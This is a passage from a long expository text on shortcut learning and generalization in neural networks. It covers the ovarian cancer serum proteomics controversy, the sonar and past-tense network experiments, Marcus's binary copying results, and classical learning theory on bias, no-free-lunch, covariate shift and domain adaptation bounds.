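In 2002, Emanuel Petricoin and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration reported in *The Lancet* that a computer could detect ovarian cancer from a drop of blood serum, even at an early stage. The result attracted a great deal of attention because doctors usually find this cancer late.

The laboratory put the serum on a coated steel chip that binds certain proteins, mixed it with a chemical that absorbs energy, and hit it with a laser. Charged molecules then flew down a tube to a detector. Light molecules arrive sooner than heavy ones with the same charge, so a molecule's arrival time gives its ratio of mass to charge. Each woman's spectrum had 15,154 intensities, one for each ratio.

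To find a pattern, the group used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, 2004) describes how it worked. The program began with 1,500 sets of 5 to 20 intensities each. For each set, it grouped women with similar intensities, much like a self-organizing map, a type of neural network that groups inputs without using their labels. It then labelled each group "cancer" or "normal" by majority vote and scored the set by how many women it classified correctly. It combined pieces of the best sets to make new ones and repeated the process for 250 generations.

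A search through hundreds of thousands of sets could easily have overfitted, so the group trained the program on samples from 50 women with cancer and 50 without, and held out the same number of each for testing. The program correctly identified all 50 held-out cancers and 47 of the 50 held-out healthy samples. It also classified all 16 samples from women with benign disease as "other", meaning unlike either group. Chance cannot explain these scores, so the cancer spectra did differ from the rest, but it remained uncertain whether the cancer had caused the difference.

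The group posted its spectra online, along with those from two further experiments. The second experiment used the same 216 blood samples on a different type of chip. The third used the new chip type and new samples, 162 from women with cancer and 91 from women without. Baggerly and colleagues, who worked at a cancer centre in Houston, had hoped to find a pattern that held in all three data sets.

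The benign samples looked nothing like the others in the first experiment but did not stand out in the second, although the blood was the same. Their spectra from the first experiment closely resembled spectra from the second, which suggested that the laboratory had changed its procedure partway through the first. Baggerly and colleagues ruled out a mix-up of files by checking that no benign spectrum appeared in both datasets. If they were right, the program had identified the benign samples by the change in procedure, much as the network in the tank story identified tanks by the weather.

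Baggerly and colleagues next tested whether patterns found in one experiment held in another. The five intensities that separated cancer from normal in the second experiment did not do so in the third. A single intensity, at a ratio of 435.46, correctly classified 238 of the 253 women in the third experiment but did not clearly separate the groups in the second. The test was imperfect because the scales of the two experiments were misaligned by more than 1%, and someone had irreversibly subtracted the background signal from the second set. Baggerly and colleagues tried several corrections for the misalignment, but the patterns from one experiment still did not hold in the other.

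The third experiment provided better evidence. Baggerly and colleagues, and independently James Sorace and Min Zhan, found that just two intensities separated all the cancer samples from all the healthy ones. One of them was at a mass-to-charge ratio of 2.79. The signal at that end of the spectrum comes largely from the energy-absorbing chemical and other noise, and even a single amino acid would have a much higher ratio. The two groups differed even there, so the laboratory had probably handled them differently, which could have affected the rest of the spectrum too.

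### The dispute over randomization

Petricoin's group replied that it was dangerous to read much into such low values, which lay outside the range it had calibrated the machine for. It said it had also mixed cancer and healthy samples at random on every chip, so machine error could not have favoured one type of sample. It argued that the difference at 2.79 might therefore reflect real but poorly understood biology. It also complained that outsiders had published criticisms of its data without asking the people who produced them.

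Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) answered these objections in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*. They agreed that nobody should diagnose cancer from such low values, although Petricoin's group had itself used values from that range. Baggerly's team had used them as a negative test, looking for a difference where there should be none. As for the mixing of samples, by December 2004 Petricoin's group had stated on its own website that the samples in the third experiment "were not randomized", explaining that it had wanted to evaluate its new robotic equipment.

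Another experiment, on a more precise machine, had a similar problem. The laboratory ran all the healthy samples before all the cancer samples, and the machine broke down partway through, which mainly affected the later spectra. The group answered that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomize the samples in that study. Baggerly and colleagues replied that 100% accuracy means little when the samples are run in this order, because a classifier could reach it by detecting how the machine had changed.

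Another team had meanwhile reported that 18 intensities that separated the groups in the second experiment also separated them perfectly in the third. Baggerly and colleagues showed that this was weak support for a biological explanation, because the third set was so easy to classify that 18 intensities chosen at random did almost as well. At 13 of the team's 18 ratios, cancer patients had the higher signal in one experiment and healthy women had it in the other, which should not happen with a protein that cancer raises. Baggerly, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Signal in Noise*, concluded that the pattern behind one such success was biologically implausible and that the method, properly applied, did not classify the data accurately.

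The reanalysis makes a strong case that the laboratory's procedures differed between the groups, but it doesn't prove that the blood contained no sign of cancer. Baggerly and colleagues argued only that the data could not tell the two explanations apart. Running the same serum again in random order would have been a more direct test, as Pomerleau's changes to the grass were for his driving network. Unlike the programs in most of the medical studies above, the blood test's program combined a search with a clustering method and had no hidden layers trained by backpropagation. But the problem was in the data, so a backpropagation network trained on the same spectra could have used the same differences.

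Careful handling would not have solved the problems caused by the choice of comparison group. *A critical assessment of SELDI-TOF-MS for biomarker discovery in serum and tissue* points out that earlier studies of ovarian cancer had often compared women with advanced cancer to healthy women, and that most of the proteins they found change in many illnesses. Such a protein reflects real biology, but it is still an unintended cue if a doctor needs to know whether a woman's ovarian mass is cancerous or benign. The paper reports a later study that therefore compared patients with cancer to patients with benign tumours. That study also followed strict protocols and used an independent group of patients for validation.

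### Checklists and what they ask for

Researchers who develop medical prediction models now have several checklists to follow. TRIPOD-AI and CREMLS set out what a paper should report about a model and its data. PROBAST helps readers judge a study's risk of bias, with questions about its participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Together, the three checklists cover most of the mistakes on the Freiburg list.

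Practice has improved less than the guidance. Only 14 of the 62 cancer studies examined in *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning* included an external validation. In *Artificial Neural Networks in Lung Cancer Research*, overfitting was still the most common bias. The criticism continued in March 2026 with a preprint by Collins, Dhiman and Tsegaye, *A critical review of clinical prediction models in oncology: is this SEERious research?* SEER is an American cancer registry.

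Baggerly and colleagues had asked laboratories to publish the order in which they ran their samples, along with clinical information about the patients, which is a more specific request than external validation. They suggested the existing reporting standard for gene-activity data as a model. With the run order, an outsider can see whether the cancer samples were run last.

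## Experiments on how networks generalize beyond their training examples

In some experiments of the 1980s and 1990s, researchers knew what rule a network should learn, or at least controlled which cases its training set covered. They could then test the network on cases missing from that set and measure how far it departed from the intended rule. By contrast, Baggerly and colleagues could not say what a sound blood test for ovarian cancer would have measured, because nobody knew.

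### Sonar echoes and viewing angles

In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski published a study of a network that learned to tell sonar echoes off a metal cylinder, standing in for a mine, from echoes off a roughly cylindrical rock. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the file that describes their data, lists 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from rock. Each echo consists of 60 numbers, which give the energy in different frequency bands. The cylinder echoes span 90 degrees of viewing angle and the rock echoes span 180. The angle matters because a long object sends back a different echo from its side than from its end.

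Gorman and Sejnowski first divided the 208 echoes at random into 13 groups of 16. They trained networks on 12 groups and tested them on the other, repeating this until they had tested on every group. The networks did poorly on a few groups, presumably because those groups contained echoes from angles that were rare in the training set. For a second series, they therefore split the echoes into two halves of 104 and tried to balance the angles between them.

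| Hidden units | Random split: training | Random split: test | Balanced split: training | Balanced split: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 77.1% | 79.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 81.9% | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 84.5% | 100% | 89.2% |

With 12 hidden units, the error rate on test echoes fell from 15.3% on the random split to 9.6% when the training set was chosen to include echoes from similar angles, even though the network had only 104 training echoes instead of 192. The gap roughly measures how much the network relied on training echoes from similar angles. If it had learned something that all cylinder echoes share, a few missing angles would have made little difference. Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each echo the label of the most similar known echo, scored 82.7% on the same data, two points below the network's score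 on the random split.

The measure is rough because the database did not include the actual angles. Gorman and Sejnowski grouped echoes whose 60 numbers were similar and divided each group between the two halves. Most test echoes therefore had a close relative in the training set, so the 90.4% is probably an overestimate. They also used only one balanced split. Each test set in the random series had only 16 echoes, so a single echo changed the score by more than six percentage points, and the network would have scored poorly on some sets by chance anyway.

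Holding out every echo from one range of angles would have been a harder test, and closer to what a submarine might encounter. The echoes also seem to have come from one cylinder and one rock. If so, neither score shows whether the network could have recognized a different mine.

### The past tense of new verbs

English verbs offer a clearer standard for judging generalization, since nearly every new verb forms its past tense with -ed. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) trained a network to turn the sounds of a verb's stem into those of its past tense. They wanted to show that a network could behave as though it followed the -ed rule without containing any such rule.

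The network had 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden units. Each unit stood for a combination of features from three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants that interrupt the breath, as in "came". Every input unit was connected to every output unit, giving 211,600 weights. Rumelhart and McClelland adjusted the weights with Rosenblatt's perceptron procedure.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network to produce the past tenses of ten very common English verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. Then they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. Soon after the new verbs were added, the network began to favour forms like "gived" for irregular verbs that it had got right before. Children go through a similar stage. By the end of training, the network made almost no errors on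 the 420 verbs.

The test used 86 rarer verbs that the network had not met in training, 72 of them regular. The network got over 90% of the output features right. That figure overstates its performance, because a form with a tenth of its features wrong may not be a word. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore also turned the output into whole words, through a competition between possible forms, and counted any form with a strength of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their results for the regular verbs were as follows.

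| Forms that reached the threshold | Regular verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct past tense | 48 |
| The correct past tense and at least one wrong form | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, counted every row but the first as failures, or 24 of the 72 verbs (33%). They considered 20 of these serious. They singled out "membled" for the past tense of "mail", "toureder" for "tour", "squakt" for "squat" and "maded" for "mate". For all four verbs, the correct form also reached the threshold. Counting only the verbs for which no correct form reached it gives a failure rate of 12 of 72, or 17%. Rumelhart and McClelland thought that an extra network could filter out the odd forms, most of which were near the threshold, but they had not built one. Pinker and Prince replied that no adult speaker hesitates between "kid" and "kidded"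 or is stumped by "soak", one of the six verbs that produced no answer.

Pinker and Prince also explained why the network failed on new verbs. The -ed rule applies to any stem, but nothing in the network represented a stem. Training had only linked particular sounds to other sounds, so the network could fail on a new verb that shared too few sounds with the training verbs, or shared sounds with the wrong ones. For example, it gave "sept" as the past tense of "sip", apparently on the model of "sleep" and "slept". Sandeep Prasada and Pinker later tested the network on invented verbs. Marcus (1998) reports in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that it had trouble with verbs unlike its training examples, producing "imin" for "smeeb" and "bro" for "ploanth".

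The output "membled" departs from the intended rule, but the experiment's design makes the cause hard to isolate. Rumelhart and McClelland coded words in an unusual way, and the program had to reassemble each word from hundreds of overlapping features. That reassembly may have contributed as much to "membled" as what the network had learned.

Defenders of networks also questioned whether people follow the rule as strictly as Pinker and Prince supposed. McClelland and Patterson argued that a rule should be acquired suddenly and apply regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, whereas children learn the past tense gradually and both sound and meaning affect the result. If they are right, people normally rely on resemblance to known verbs too, though "toureder" would still be a strange error.

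Later networks dropped the 1986 coding scheme. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, called the original model "severely outmoded" and repeated the task with encoder-decoder networks, in which one part reads the stem and another writes the past tense. They concluded that modern networks performed well enough to be reconsidered as models of language. Seidenberg and Plaut, reviewing the debate after 25 years, found it unclear who had won.

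### A network that could copy only even numbers

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, trained a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs to copy ten-digit binary numbers. It learned to do this when he trained it on all 1,024 numbers, but when he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0, it failed on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers made no difference.

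For example, in a four-digit binary version of the task, the eight even numbers run from 0000 to 1110. At least two rules fit all eight: "copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0". The second rule gets all eight odd numbers wrong, though only in the last digit. If Marcus had held out two of the even numbers for testing, both rules would have given the right answers.

Backpropagation leads to the second rule because it adjusts the weights into each output unit separately. Let *o* be the current output of the unit for the last digit, *t* its target, *h* the activity of a hidden unit that feeds it, and η the learning rate. After each example, the weight between them changes by

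Δ*w* = η (*t* − *o*) *o* (1 − *o*) *h*.

With the usual S-shaped activation function, *o* and *h* always lie between 0 and 1. Because *t* is 0 for every even number, the change is always negative. If η is 1, *o* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.8, the weight changes by −0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1. Each further even number lowers the weight again, and the steps shrink only as *o* approaches 0. No example raises a weight into this unit, so the unit learns to output 0 whatever the input.

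The other three output units get both 0s and 1s as targets and learn to copy. Their targets do not appear in the equation that updates the last unit's weights, so what they learn doesn't carry over to those weights. Training them does change what the shared hidden layer responds to, but Marcus's simulations suggest that this isn't enough, because the last unit must still learn what to do with the hidden activity.

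The last input unit has a similar problem. Training changes each weight leaving an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity. The last unit's activity is 0 for every even number, so its weights keep their random starting values. When the network is given 1111, the last input adds a little meaningless activity to the hidden layer, and the last output generally stays at 0.

Marcus generalized the result by defining a "training space", which contains every input whose feature values each occurred somewhere in the training set, even if the combination is new. If a network is trained on 101 and 011, the space includes 111 but not 110, because no training example ended in 0. Networks can do well on new inputs inside the space. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two families, such as who was whose mother. It got three of the other four right in one run and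 all four in another. But each person had a separate unit, so the network could not have extended what it had learned to a new relative.

Training on more even numbers does not help, since the last binary digit of an even number is always 0. Marcus found the same problem with words. He trained a different kind of network to predict the next word in sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Given "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket".

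People asked to continue the pattern said that 1111 becomes 1111, though Marcus had tested this only informally. He did not regard the network's answer to 1111 as a mathematical mistake, because no training example ended in 1 and the network had extended that regularity. He also cited a 1997 experiment by DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, in which people extended linear, exponential and quadratic functions beyond their training range and a network could not do so adequately.

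### Was it a failure of learning or of perception?

Jeff Elman, who had designed the type of word-prediction network that Marcus tested, thought this kind of failure was harmless. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), he compared an input unit that is never active in training to the visual system of a cat raised without horizontal stripes, which does not develop cells that respond to them. He added that human infants bring months or years of other experience to an experiment, whereas a network usually has only the training set.

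The comparison fits the basic experiment but not a variation that Marcus described in a later book chapter, *Relations between Variables*. He gave a network that processed four-digit binary numbers an extra input that acted as a switch. With the switch in one position, the network had to copy the number, and in the other it had to invert the number by turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. He trained it to invert all 16 numbers but to copy only the even ones. The last input unit and the last output unit had both been active many times during training, yet the network still failed to copy 1111.

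The training examples for the last digit help explain this. In them, inverting changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, and copying leaves 0 unchanged. One rule that fits all three cases is to output 1 only if the switch is set to "invert" and the digit is 0, which a single threshold unit can do. That rule fails for copying a final 1, and a network needs hidden units to represent a rule that covers all four cases. Marcus's network had hidden units, but its training examples didn't require it to use them this way.

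Elman also showed that networks can generalize to some word combinations missing from their training examples. He trained one on simple artificial sentences in which "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. After 5,000 training steps, the network still did not predict "boy" as a possible next word after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 steps it did, because "boy" had otherwise appeared in the same positions as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", and the hidden layer now represented these words similarly.

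Marcus replied that this was a different task. Several words can follow "talks to", so the network only had to assign "boy" to a familiar class, whereas copying requires a separate output for each input. He had also found that such generalizations could disappear. One network predicted "Susan" and "Mary" equally strongly, at about 0.7, after "John blickets", where "blickets" was a new verb. As he trained it further on "John blickets Susan", it became less and less likely to predict "Mary".

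Elman similarly reported that if "boy" was a common word but never appeared as an object, the network was less likely to fill the gap. This is often sensible, since some gaps are real features of a language. For example, English speakers say "the ice disappeared" but not "she disappeared the ice". But an accidental gap in a large training set gives the network the same evidence as a real one.

### Changing the encoding or the architecture

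A different encoding makes the copying problem easy. Suppose that instead of four units for four digits, the network has one input unit whose activity is the number, from 0 to 15, and one output unit that multiplies this activity by a weight. Copying 2, 4 and 6 correctly requires a weight of 1, and with that weight the network also copies 7 and 15. Marcus accepted this but pointed out that such a network can learn little else, because with one weight, and perhaps a constant, it can represent only straight lines.

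Critics of his argument suggested another solution, which keeps the digits separate. A small network reads the number one digit at a time, using the same weight in every position. From the first three digits of the even numbers, it learns that 0 becomes 0 and 1 becomes 1, and it then applies this to the fourth. Convolutional networks share weights across an image in the same way.

Marcus objected that a network of this kind merely carries out the instruction "copy each digit" and so offers no alternative to rules. That is a fair point about theories of the mind, which were his subject, but whether the design counts as a rule doesn't matter to someone who wants a working classifier. The builder does have to know in advance that the positions should be treated alike. If the task had been to round numbers down to the nearest even number, the sliding network would have been wrong about every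 odd number, while Marcus's original network would have been right.

Current language models easily continue "a blicket is a". They represent a rare word as a series of fragments that are common in their training text, so a new word doesn't require an untrained unit. They also apply the same weights throughout a passage. The first is a change of encoding and the second a change of architecture, the two remedies that Marcus's critics proposed. Current models are also trained on vastly more text in which words recur. Marcus's result still holds for the networks he analysed, but it doesn't apply to neural networks in general, as he himself acknowledged.

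### From designed gaps to natural data

Marcus's copying experiment is strong evidence about what caused the network's errors, because he chose the rule, removed one feature value from the training set and found errors in exactly that digit. The equation for the weights explains these errors, and the same reasoning applies to any network that learns in this way and has an output whose target never varies. The sonar and past-tense results are closer to real use, but their causes are less certain.

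Natural data seldom have such clean gaps. Gorman and Sejnowski's training sets probably included a few echoes from the rarer angles. Marcus compared a training set with every odd number to one with none, which does not show what would happen if one number in a hundred were odd. The last output unit would then sometimes have a target of 1, and its weights would sometimes rise. The unit might learn to copy the digit, or the network might memorize the few odd numbers and continue to fail on others. The outcome could depend on the number of hidden units, the length of training and the number of odd examples.

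Marcus also knew where to look for the error, because he could list every feature of his inputs, see that one never varied in training, and test the network on numbers where it did. Researchers who train networks on photographs have no such list of features to check.

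## What theory said before 2012

Marcus could trace his network's errors to one equation because he knew which input never varied. Theorists of the same period studied the more general problem of what justifies a learner's predictions about new cases. By 2010 they had explained why a learner needs assumptions that its data cannot supply, and had worked out how much a change in the data can increase its error. They could say much less about which of two cues a network would use when both worked.

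### Four rules that fit the same photographs

Tom Mitchell argued in his 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner without bias can only repeat the labels it has already seen. By "bias" he meant what researchers now call inductive bias.

To illustrate the argument with a simplified version of the tank photographs, suppose a learner receives only whether each photograph is dark and whether it contains a tank-like outline. There are then four kinds of photograph and 2^4 = 16 possible rules for labelling them. The training set has only two of the four kinds, dark photographs with an outline (labelled "tank") and bright ones without (labelled "no tank"), so four of the 16 rules fit it perfectly.

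| Rule | Bright, with an outline | Dark, without an outline |
|---|---|---|
| "Tank" if dark | No tank | Tank |
| "Tank" if there is an outline | Tank | No tank |
| "Tank" only if both | No tank | No tank |
| "Tank" if either | Tank | Tank |

For each of the unseen kinds, two rules give "tank" and two give "no tank". A learner with no preference among the four rules has no basis for an answer, and another thousand photographs of the familiar kinds would not eliminate any of the rules. The learner needs something besides the photographs to choose between them, such as the knowledge that the army is looking for vehicles.

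*The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved a much more general result of this kind, known as a no-free-lunch theorem. It measured error only on inputs absent from the training set. Loosely speaking, for any two learning methods, the first has the lower error under as many possible true rules as the second does. In the table, a learner that follows the outline gets both unseen kinds right if the outline rule is true, neither if the brightness rule is true, and one of the two in the remaining cases. Its average accuracy is 50%, the same as for a learner that follows brightness. The theorem also applies to cross-validation, which, averaged over all possible rules, does no better than picking whichever method did worst on held-out data.

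The no free lunch result depends on giving every possible true rule the same weight. This is equivalent to assuming that a separate coin toss decided each input's label, so the labels already seen could not help predict the rest. Few people believe the world is like this. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, argued for a universal bias based on algorithmic information theory, which measures a rule's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. This bias gives more weight to rules with shorter programs, and a learner that uses it can do well on any problem with enough structure.

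A preference for short programs is a good answer to the claim that all learners are equal, but it would not have helped the tank project. A program that adds up pixel values and compares the total with a threshold is surely shorter than one that recognizes tanks, so the preference would favour the brightness rule.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians use "bias" for something else, namely systematic error. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied this idea to networks. Let *f*(*x*; *D*) be the output for input *x* after training on the set *D*, and let E[*y* | *x*] be the average label of inputs like *x*, which is the best possible output if the penalty is the squared error. Averaged over all the training sets of a given size that someone might have collected, the squared distance between the two splits into two parts:

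E_D[(*f*(*x*; *D*) − E[*y* | *x*])²] = (E_D[*f*(*x*; *D*)] − E[*y* | *x*])² + E_D[(*f*(*x*; *D*) − E_D[*f*(*x*; *D*)])²].

The first term is the squared bias, which is the squared error of the average output. The second is the variance, which measures how much the output changes from one training set to another. Suppose 80% of photographs like *x* show a tank, and three equally likely training sets lead to outputs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average output is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.01. The variance is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.027, and the total is about 0.037.

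A network with one hidden unit can represent few rules, so it usually has high bias. Adding hidden units lowers the bias but tends to make the network more sensitive to chance patterns in its training set. More examples make it possible to reduce both the bias and this sensitivity, but Geman and colleagues thought that perception would require impossibly many, and that faster computers would not make up for the shortage.

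They also saw that the hard problems involve extrapolation, which means predicting in regions the training set does not cover. One of their tasks was to learn a wavy boundary inside a rectangle from 100 points. Far to the left or right of the rectangle, a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions depend on where the outermost training points happened to fall. With more training points, the predicted boundary there settles into a straight horizontal line, while the true boundary stays wavy.

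The tank photographs have the same problem. If every training set collected in the army's way leads the network to learn the brightness rule, the network always outputs "no tank" for a tank in sunshine. The output has zero variance, so the error is entirely bias, and collecting more photographs in the same way cannot reduce it.

Geman and colleagues recommended flexible methods for problems that did not require extrapolation. Engineers at General Motors had recorded 80 process variables for 470 castings of engine parts, far too few to cover all possible settings. A method that splits the data into boxes still found settings that cut the scrap rate by over 75%. The engineers needed only one good region within the range of their data, so they did not have to predict what would happen elsewhere.

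Geman and colleagues concluded that builders of perceptual systems would have to "prewire the important generalizations". They tested the idea on handwritten digits stored as 16-by-16 grids of black or white pixels. A nearest-neighbour classifier that counted differing pixels did about as well as a backpropagation network. The same classifier did significantly better when they instead measured how far one digit had to be bent to match another, using a measure that ignored shifts in position.

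They were too pessimistic about what networks could learn from very large datasets. Convolutional networks did provide some of the structure they asked for, by building in some tolerance for shifted objects. But neither this structure nor their bending measure would make a network detect tanks rather than weather, because a built-in bias helps only with the variation its designer had in mind.

People who used networks could read a plain version of all this in Sarle (1997), *Neural Network FAQ, part 3 of 7*, a regular posting to an internet discussion group. Sarle complained of "blithe assertions" that networks generalize, and listed three conditions that are usually necessary: inputs that contain enough information, a target that mostly changes little when the inputs change little, and a training set that is large and representative. The tank photographs fail the third condition. Sarle also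 called extrapolation "notoriously unreliable" and warned that large holes inside the training data could require it too.

### A guarantee that holds for the brightness rule

Learning theory also provided guarantees. A standard one applies to a learner that chooses from a finite set *F* of rules. Let *n* be the number of training examples, R̂(*f*) the fraction of them that rule *f* gets wrong, and R(*f*) its expected error rate on new examples. If the training examples are independent draws from a process *P*, and the new ones come from *P* too, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in *F* satisfies

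R(*f*) ≤ R̂(*f*) + √((ln|*F*| + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)).

The true error rate is unlikely to be much higher than the training error rate if there are many examples and not too many rules. The number of rules matters because more rules make it more likely that one fits the training set by luck.

Suppose the learner chooses among 1,000 brightness thresholds and finds one that classifies all 100 training photographs correctly. With δ set to 0.05, that threshold's true error rate is at most 22%. With 10,000 photographs, the limit would be about 2%.

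The numbers are much worse for networks. A yes-or-no network with 4,950 weights, the same number as Pomerleau's network, can represent up to 2^158,400 rules if each weight takes 32 bits. Reducing the margin to ten percentage points would require about 5.5 million examples. Sharper versions of this argument replace the number of rules with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Brightness thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can label the brighter of two photographs "tank" and the darker one "empty". But Geman and colleagues found the sample sizes from these versions "generally discouraging" as well.

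The guarantee for the brightness thresholds is correct, since the chosen rule makes few errors on further photographs taken the way the army took them. But R(*f*) is an average over *P* alone, so the guarantee does not cover photographs produced by a different process, such as the Pentagon's.

Wolpert had also shown that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together imply a low error on inputs outside the training set. In the example with four kinds of photograph, *P* never produces a tank in sunshine or an empty forest under cloud, so a rule can have an error rate of zero under *P* and still misclassify both.

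### Reweighting the training examples

If a builder knows how the new cases will differ from the old ones, one remedy is to give some training examples more weight. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input, or its probability, does not. The remedy is to multiply the penalty on each training example by

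*w*(*x*) = p_new(*x*) / p_train(*x*),

the ratio of how common such an input will be to how common it was in training. An input that will be five times as common counts five times. On average, the weighted training error then equals the error on the new cases.

In a set of 1,000 photographs like those in the earlier example, brightness gives the right label 90% of the time and outlines do so 85% of the time. If the weather is unrelated to tanks in new photographs, brightness will match the label in only half of them.

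| Group | Training photographs | Share of new photographs | Weight | Errors using brightness | Errors using outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks under cloud, empty forest in sunshine | 900 | 50% | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 0 | 135 |
| Tanks in sunshine, empty forest under cloud | 100 | 50% | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 100 | 15 |
| Total, unweighted | 1,000 | | | 100 | 150 |
| Total, weighted | 1,000 | | | 500 | 150 |

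The learner still picks the brightness rule without weights, but with them it picks the outline rule, which has 150 weighted errors compared with 500 for brightness. These totals match the two rules' error rates on the new photographs.

This counts as covariate shift only because the whole photograph determines whether it shows a tank. If the learner received only the brightness, the chance that a dark picture shows a tank would fall from 90% in the training photographs to 50% in the new ones, and weights based on brightness could not correct for that. Someone also has to know what share of the new photographs belongs to each group, which usually requires suspecting beforehand that the weather matters.

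Shimodaira's analysis shows that, with a large sample, the density ratio is the best weight if none of the available rules is exactly right. If one of them is, equal weights are best, so no reweighting is needed. For example, a rule that recognized every tank would make no errors in either group, so it would beat the brightness rule in the table without reweighting. Reweighting also wouldn't help a network large enough to memorize all 1,000 photographs, because it would have no errors to weight.

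Large weights also make the result less stable, since in the table it depends heavily on 100 photographs. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, discuss a compromise that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. To choose the power, they proposed weighting the held-out errors as well. In one simulation, they fitted a straight line to a curve using 150 noisy points, most of them to the left of the test points. The average test error over 1,000 runs was 0.356 when they chose the power by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they used weighted cross-validation, close to the 0.069 they could have reached by using the test points to choose it. Ordinary held-out testing had led to the wrong choice, as it does in the tank story.

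Reweighting does not help with the original 200 photographs, which include no tanks in sunshine and no empty forest under cloud. The weight for those groups would be 0.5 divided by zero, and there are no examples to apply it to. The 200 photographs all belong to the other two groups and get the same weight, so weighting them makes no difference. Sugiyama and colleagues assume that the ratio is finite, and a footnote limits their method to "weak" extrapolation, into regions that have at least a few training examples.

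### A bound for two different sources of data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allowed the training and test data to come from different processes, which they called the source and the target. (One of the team was Fernando Pereira, very probably the computer scientist who had passed on the tank story in RISKS fifteen years earlier.) Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound for any rule *h* in a class *H* is

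ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(*h*) is the error rate on the target, which the builder wants to know, and ε_S(*h*) is the error rate on the source. Any two rules in *H* disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and *d*(S, T) is twice the largest gap between these fractions over all pairs of rules. λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single rule in *H* can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in *H* does well on both, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce a rule that works on the target.

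Suppose *H* contains only the brightness rule and a perfect tank recognizer. The two rules give the same answer on all of the army's photographs and different answers on half of the Pentagon's, so the distance term is 0.5. The recognizer makes no errors on either set, so λ is 0, and both rules have a source error of 0. For each rule, the bound on the error rate on the Pentagon's photographs is 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 50%. The brightness rule's actual error rate there is 50%, and the recognizer's is zero. The bound shows that the learned rule could fail on the Pentagon's photographs, but the builder can't use it to determine which of the two rules the learner has found.

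The distance term has a practical advantage, which is that builders can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues showed that, for a closely related distance, this amounts to training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more easily it succeeds, the greater the distance. Estimating λ requires target labels, however, and the sampling term they add is

4√((2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m*),

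where *v* is the VC dimension of *H* and *m* is the number of unlabelled inputs from each side. For *v* = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.5 with 100 photographs from each side, so the bound is useless, and about 0.19 with 10,000. A builder also needs photographs from the target, and in the tank story nobody had any until the Pentagon supplied them. The bound is a ceiling, so it gives no forecast of how much accuracy a classifier will in fact lose on another collection, which later researchers had to measure.

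### Regularities on the surface

*Trading Spaces* (1997), by the philosopher Andy Clark and the cognitive scientist Chris Thornton, came closer to addressing which regularities learners pick up. It distinguished two kinds. Type-1 regularities appear directly in the statistics of the raw inputs, as when a label is more common when a particular input is on. Type-2 regularities concern relations between inputs and become visible only after the data is recoded in the right way. Clark and Thornton argued that learners generally pick up type-1 regularities and miss type-2 ones, because there are endless ways to recode a dataset and the raw statistics don't indicate which one will work.

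In the tank photographs, brightness is close to type 1. Clouds make every pixel a little darker, so each pixel alone weakly predicts the label. A tank that might be anywhere in the frame has hardly any consistent effect on a single pixel, so a network has to use the relations between pixels to detect it.

Their example was the parity of four binary digits, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. With all 16 inputs in the training set, each digit by itself is useless for predicting the label. Holding out 1111, which is even, leaves seven inputs that begin with 1, of which four are odd and three are even. The same is true for each of the other positions. Every surface statistic relevant to 1111 therefore slightly favors "odd", the wrong answer.

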